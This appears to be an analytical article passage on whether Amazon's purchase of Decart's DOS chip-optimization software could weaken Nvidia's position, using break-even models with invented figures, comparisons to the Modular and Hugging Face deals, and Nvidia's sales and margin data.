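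Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year. If that includes all makers' chips and the pace stays the same, AWS will install about 4.5 million accelerators in two years, and Nvidia's 2 million will make up about 44%. Nvidia's share of the computing power would probably be higher, since its chips tend to be faster. The pace is likely to rise as Amazon spends more, so Trainium's share could grow even if Amazon buys every GPU it has planned.

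Amazon and Nvidia also depend on each other in other ways. Nvidia signed a new agreement with AWS in the third quarter, so it is a customer as well as a supplier. Amazon is also designing Trainium4 to support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion connection. At the estimated price of a GB200, 2 million GPUs would cost about $106 billion. Nvidia has good reason to keep that business, and Amazon can't replace that many GPUs with Trainium while TSMC limits its supply.

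Amazon earns money whichever chip its cloud customers choose, but Jassy said on the October call that owning the chip design gave AWS a cost advantage, so Amazon has a reason to move customers to Trainium. Outside AWS, Amazon won't have Nvidia GPUs to offer as an alternative, so a buyer whose software runs badly on Trainium is likely to go back to Nvidia.

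## From 2027: what would have to happen for the purchase to weaken Nvidia's hold

The argument that the purchase will hurt Nvidia has three steps: Decart's optimization software, DOS, reduces the cost of moving AI work to Trainium; more buyers therefore move; and Nvidia loses sales or has to lower its prices. All three have to hold, and they depend on decisions that Amazon, its customers and Nvidia haven't made yet.

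### When moving pays

For a single company, moving to a cheaper chip pays if

(saving rate × yearly chip spending − yearly upkeep) × number of years > porting cost

The saving rate is the share of its bill that the company saves by doing the same work on the new chip. The porting cost is the one-off expense of moving the software, and upkeep is the extra engineering it requires each year afterwards. The company breaks even when its yearly chip spending equals

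(porting cost ÷ number of years + yearly upkeep) ÷ saving rate

Suppose a company would pay $5 million to move its software to Trainium and $1 million a year for upkeep. Moving would cut its chip spending by 30%, and it wants to recover its costs within two years. Its break-even chip spending before the move is (5 ÷ 2 + 1) ÷ 0.30, or about $11.7 million a year. If it spends less than that, the savings won't cover the costs in two years.

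Better software can change this result in several ways. All the figures below are invented:

| What the software does | Saving rate | Porting cost | Yearly upkeep | Break-even spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | $5 million | $1 million | $11.7 million |
| Cuts porting and upkeep to a quarter | 30% | $1.25 million | $0.25 million | $2.9 million |
| Makes Trainium 15% more productive | 39.1% | $5 million | $1 million | $8.9 million |
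| Cuts porting and upkeep to a quarter, and makes Nvidia's chips 15% more productive | 19.5% | $1.25 million | $0.25 million | $4.5 million |

The last case matters because DOS also runs on Nvidia's chips. If an Nvidia chip does 15% more work in an hour, each unit of work costs 87% of what it did before (1 ÷ 1.15). Trainium's cost per unit of work then rises from 70% of Nvidia's to 80.5%, so the customer saves 19.5% instead of 30%. If DOS sped up both chips equally, the saving would stay at 30%.

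The planning period also makes a large difference, because a company that expects to replace its model after one year has to recover the whole porting cost in that year. Its break-even spending is $20 million at the original costs and $5 million at a quarter of those costs.

### How much of the porting cost DOS could remove

Cutting the cost to a quarter is a generous assumption. Decart's claim that DOS shortens the work from months to weeks applies to tuning, which is only part of a move. Suppose $2 million of the $5 million pays for tuning and $3 million pays for retesting the system, adapting the tools around it and training staff. If DOS cut the tuning cost by 90%, the company would still pay $3.2 million to move. With the same upkeep, its break-even spending would fall to $8.7 million rather than $2.9 million.

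AI-written kernels could also make porting cheaper, regardless of who owns DOS. If coding agents halve porting and upkeep costs, break-even spending drops to $5.8 million even without DOS. Some of the customers who move to Trainium in 2027 would then have moved without the purchase.

The investor Guo Tao told Lu that DOS would raise the utilization of Amazon's chips and make models easier to port. But he considers Amazon's software clearly less mature than Nvidia's, so he doesn't expect the purchase to close the gap at once.

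### Which buyers would change their minds

The largest AI companies already pay their own engineers to tune models for several makers' chips. Porting costs them more than it costs a small company, but they also spend more on chips. If a laboratory had to pay $50 million to move and $10 million a year for upkeep, it would break even at about $117 million a year in chip spending. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year is far above that, so cheaper porting would save it some money but wouldn't change its decision.

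Companies that use models through Bedrock have no code to port, so DOS wouldn't change their decision either. Cheaper porting should therefore matter most to companies that have enough of their own software to make moving expensive but spend too little on chips to justify the expense.

Faster code on Trainium has a different effect. Two invented companies would gain or lose these amounts over two years by moving, with the same costs and saving rates as in the earlier table:

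| | Spends $5 million a year | Spends $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without better software | Loses $4.0 million | Gains $53 million |
| Porting and upkeep at a quarter of the cost | Gains $1.3 million | Gains $58 million |
| Trainium 15% more productive | Loses $3.1 million | Gains $71 million |

The smaller company will move only if porting gets cheaper, while the larger one would move anyway and gain much more from speed. But DOS can give a large laboratory only the improvements that its own engineers haven't already found. Decart's best public result is a video model that Calcalist reported running four times faster on Trainium3. This is evidence of speed, but little indication of what a move would cost a smaller company.

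Making it easier to move between chips also makes it easier to leave Trainium. Suppose a company has moved to Trainium, and Nvidia then offers the same work for 10% less. At the original porting and upkeep costs, going back would pay off only if the company spent at least $35 million a year on Trainium. At a quarter of those costs, the threshold would fall to $8.75 million, so a customer spending $10 million a year would leave instead of staying.

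Amazon therefore wants software that makes Trainium easy to adopt, which is a narrower goal than portability between chips. If a customer leaves Trainium, Amazon loses less when the customer returns to Nvidia GPUs on AWS than when it moves to Google's TPUs, because AWS still collects rent on the GPUs.

The model also leaves out whether customers can get the chips. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites an analyst's estimate that a full Trainium3 system costs about 50% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia one. If customers received all of that saving, the invented company would break even without DOS at $7 million of spending a year. Many companies spend more than that, but few of them have moved, which suggests that Amazon keeps part of the saving, that moving costs more than these figures assume, or that Amazon's largest customers have taken most of the supply.

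### Whether DOS will stay neutral

Before the sale, DOS was neutral in that Decart sold it for chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon and made no chips itself. Neither Amazon nor Decart has said publicly whether Amazon will keep supporting all three.

Amazon has a strong reason to keep the Nvidia version. In August, it agreed to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to its data centers in 2027 and 2028, five months after a deal for more than 1 million, according to a TechCrunch article that Autobound (2026) quotes. The new order covers Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra GPUs. Someone has to tune software for each kind, and Decart's engineers already know how. But Amazon could do this tuning for its own data centers without selling the results to anyone else.

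Amazon looks least likely to keep supporting the TPU version. AWS doesn't rent out TPUs, so faster software for them would mostly help Google, a direct cloud competitor. It could also help Anthropic, an Amazon customer that runs on both TPUs and Trainium and in which Amazon owns a stake. Amazon might support TPUs for Anthropic's sake, though Anthropic's own engineers can do much of this work.

What Amazon does with the software will largely decide how the purchase affects Nvidia:

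| Amazon's choice | Who would benefit | Likely effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Use DOS only for its own models and services | Amazon and Bedrock customers | Amazon may need fewer GPUs, but customers with CUDA code stay |
| Add the Trainium version to its free software for the chip | Companies that run their own models on Trainium | Cheaper to leave, and no help for Nvidia's chips |
| Keep licensing DOS for all three makers' chips | Customers of every cloud | Cheaper to leave, but Nvidia's chips also get faster |
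| Publish all the code | Everyone, including Nvidia | The same, and Nvidia can copy the best ideas |

Adding the Trainium version to Amazon's free software would most strengthen the three-step argument. It would also fit Amazon's decision to publish the code of TorchNeuron, its PyTorch software for Trainium. Future buyers of Trainium systems outside AWS would benefit too.

When Decart raised money in May, it said hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were licensing DOS, but it didn't name them. It also hadn't disclosed its revenue by the time its talks with Amazon became public, according to *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup* (Bishop, 2026). Even if licenses brought in $50 million a year, that would be less than 1% of the reported price, so Amazon could end the licensing business without much financial loss.

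It is unclear whether Amazon will take over the existing contracts. DOS will become less useful as new chips and models come out, even to a customer with a permanent right to use it, because the people who update it are moving to Amazon. A rival cloud company might not want Amazon's updates anyway. To tune a customer's system, engineers usually need to know which models it runs, on which chips and how heavily, and few cloud companies would want to give a competitor that information. The purchase could therefore reduce the supply of neutral optimization software even if Amazon offers to continue every license.

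### Modular and Hugging Face

Two other sales in 2026 raised the same question, and in both cases the companies addressed it in public.

In June, Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, agreed to buy Modular, which makes the Mojo language and a compiler for several makers' GPUs. The deal was expected to close in the second half of the year, according to Evertiq's *Qualcomm acquires AI software company Modular* (2026). Modular has since released Mojo under the Apache 2.0 license, according to its post *Mojo🔥 is now open source!*, and then made the source code of its larger product, MAX, available. Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* explains that developers can now read, change and extend MAX's compiler, as well as the software that runs compiled models and the code that supports each type of chip.

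These releases partly protect users. Qualcomm can't take back an Apache license for code that people already have, so if it lost interest in Nvidia's or AMD's chips, other programmers could continue the work on Mojo. "Source available" is a weaker term, because it means that people can read the code but doesn't by itself specify what they may do with it. Neither release obliges Qualcomm to pay engineers to write fast kernels for its competitors' next chips.

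Qualcomm sells few AI accelerators for data centers, so it has little to lose if customers can switch chips freely. Amazon would like Nvidia's customers to move to Trainium, but it also has existing Trainium customers to keep.

In the second purchase, Nvidia agreed in September to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would continue to support accelerators from many makers and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips to build on it. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and many of them would notice if Nvidia broke that promise.

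Nvidia promised only functional portability, though, which is easier to provide than performance portability. Hugging Face's software could run on Trainium and TPUs for years while Nvidia's engineers made sure that new models ran best on Nvidia's GPUs.

Amazon has made no comparable promise about DOS and faces less pressure to make one. DOS has a few unnamed licensees instead of a large public community, and outsiders have never seen its code. In an earlier case, ZLUDA ended badly for users after AMD withdrew its support.

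The Modular and Hugging Face deals show that a chipmaker can make commitments at the time of a sale to reassure users, but they are too recent to show whether buyers keep such software neutral. Amazon's deal still needs regulatory clearance, so Amazon has time to make similar commitments.

### What Nvidia could lose

Digital Applied puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at roughly 80% but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. According to Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in his April letter to shareholders that virtually all AI so far had run on Nvidia's chips, but that "a new shift has started." He was promoting Amazon's own chips at the time.

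Nvidia's sales show no sign of such a shift. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sells, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier.

The customers most likely to switch if porting gets cheaper seem to account for a small share of Nvidia's sales. If 1,000 companies that each spend $5 million a year on Nvidia chips moved all their work to Trainium, $5 billion a year would go with them. Nvidia's data-center business is selling at a rate of about $430 billion a year, so it would lose about 1% of its sales. The loss could be smaller because much of what the companies pay to rent chips goes to cloud providers for buildings, electricity and profit.

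Nvidia might not lose even that at first, because as long as other customers are waiting for GPUs, a company that leaves only shortens the queue. The loss begins once supply catches up with demand.

Lower prices could cost Nvidia much more than lost customers would. A 10% price cut on all its data-center sales would reduce revenue by about $43 billion a year. Nvidia can afford such cuts because it spends about $25 to produce goods it sells for $100. If it lowered that price by 30%, to $70, its gross margin would still be 64%, though its gross profit on each chip would fall by 40%.

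If Nvidia cut its chip prices, cloud rents would fall by a smaller percentage. If the chip accounts for 60% of what a cloud company charges, Nvidia would have to halve the chip's price to reduce the rent by 30%, which would leave Nvidia with a gross margin of about 50%. Nvidia could therefore match Trainium's price for a few important customers at little cost, but matching it for everyone would be very expensive.

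Amazon could benefit from the threat of switching even if few customers moved. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips to companies that build or rent out computing, and few to businesses with a $5 million bill. If AWS's customers became willing to accept Trainium, Amazon could bargain harder over its next order of GPUs. Two million GPUs would cost about $106 billion at the price used earlier, so a 5% discount would save $5.3 billion, most of what Amazon is paying for Decart's technology. But Amazon made its current agreement before the purchase, so any discount would probably have to wait for the next one.

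This makes Nvidia's margin a more useful sign than its revenue. If the market doubled while Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 60%, its sales would still rise by 50%. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is a drop of about three percentage points, but it is too early to attribute the drop to competition. Nvidia has just started to ship Vera Rubin, a new generation of systems, and higher production costs would reduce the margin just as lower prices would.

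### How much of Nvidia's position is software

Even a perfect version of DOS could remove only the part of Nvidia's advantage that comes from software. Analysts disagree about how large that part is.

Digital Applied argues that CUDA, rather than the chips, is the real barrier. It points out that a Trainium3 system with 144 chips has a peak speed of about 362 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, against 360 for a Blackwell system with 72 GPUs, and that CUDA has more than 4 million registered developers. Guo also says that CUDA keeps Nvidia ahead in both training and inference. But equal peak speeds don't mean equal performance on real work, and the developer count overstates the barrier because many of those developers write ordinary PyTorch and would never have to rewrite a kernel.

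Anthropic can write its own kernels for Trainium and TPUs, yet it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia's chips. CUDA's switching costs can't be the main reason for that deal. The deal fits SemiAnalysis's view that the biggest customers care more about scale and price than about software.

Nvidia's sales by type of customer partly support both sides. Hyperscale companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products in the latest quarter, or 56% of the total. Most of them design their own chips and employ kernel engineers, so they could do much of their own work without CUDA. But they also buy GPUs to rent to customers who depend on CUDA, and Nvidia doesn't publish how much of their purchases goes to each use.

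The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses, and was almost three times the amount a year earlier. Sales to hyperscale companies grew by about 70%. Nvidia is therefore growing fastest among customers that mostly have no chip of their own. The reason may be software, or it may be that these customers can buy complete, working systems from Nvidia, which Amazon won't offer outside its cloud until late 2027.

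The Information reports that three specialized cloud companies, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, have turned down Google's TPUs. This may be because their customers want CUDA, or because the companies want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, which supplies their most important product. Nebius and CoreWeave are among the first to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, but so is Google Cloud, which sells TPUs. Nvidia therefore doesn't reserve its newest chips for companies that avoid competing ones.

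Networking is another part of Nvidia's position that DOS can't replace. AWS spent years developing its own network equipment, but under a deal made earlier in 2026 it is also installing Nvidia's ConnectX and Spectrum-X products, according to American Bazaar. Ian Buck, an Nvidia executive, said AWS would keep using its own equipment and use Nvidia's for important workloads and its biggest customers. If even Amazon buys Nvidia's network equipment for some of its GPUs, a company without network engineers has more reason to buy the whole system from Nvidia.

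Nvidia has also secured a great deal of future supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. These contracts help Nvidia deliver while other chipmakers wait for manufacturing capacity. But if customers left, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it no longer needed, which would give it a strong reason to cut prices and sell what it had already ordered.

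New hardware can cancel a software gain. Nvidia advertises a cost per token for Vera Rubin 35 times lower than for its GB300 systems. That figure probably reflects a favorable workload, but a much smaller improvement would be enough to cancel the gain. If Vera Rubin cut the cost of the invented company's work by 25%, the saving from moving to Trainium3 would shrink from 30% to about 7%. Even with porting and upkeep at a quarter of their original cost, the company would break even only at about $13 million a year, more than the $11.7 million it needed before DOS. Trainium4 could restore the saving when it arrives in the second half of 2027, if Amazon has tuned software ready for it.
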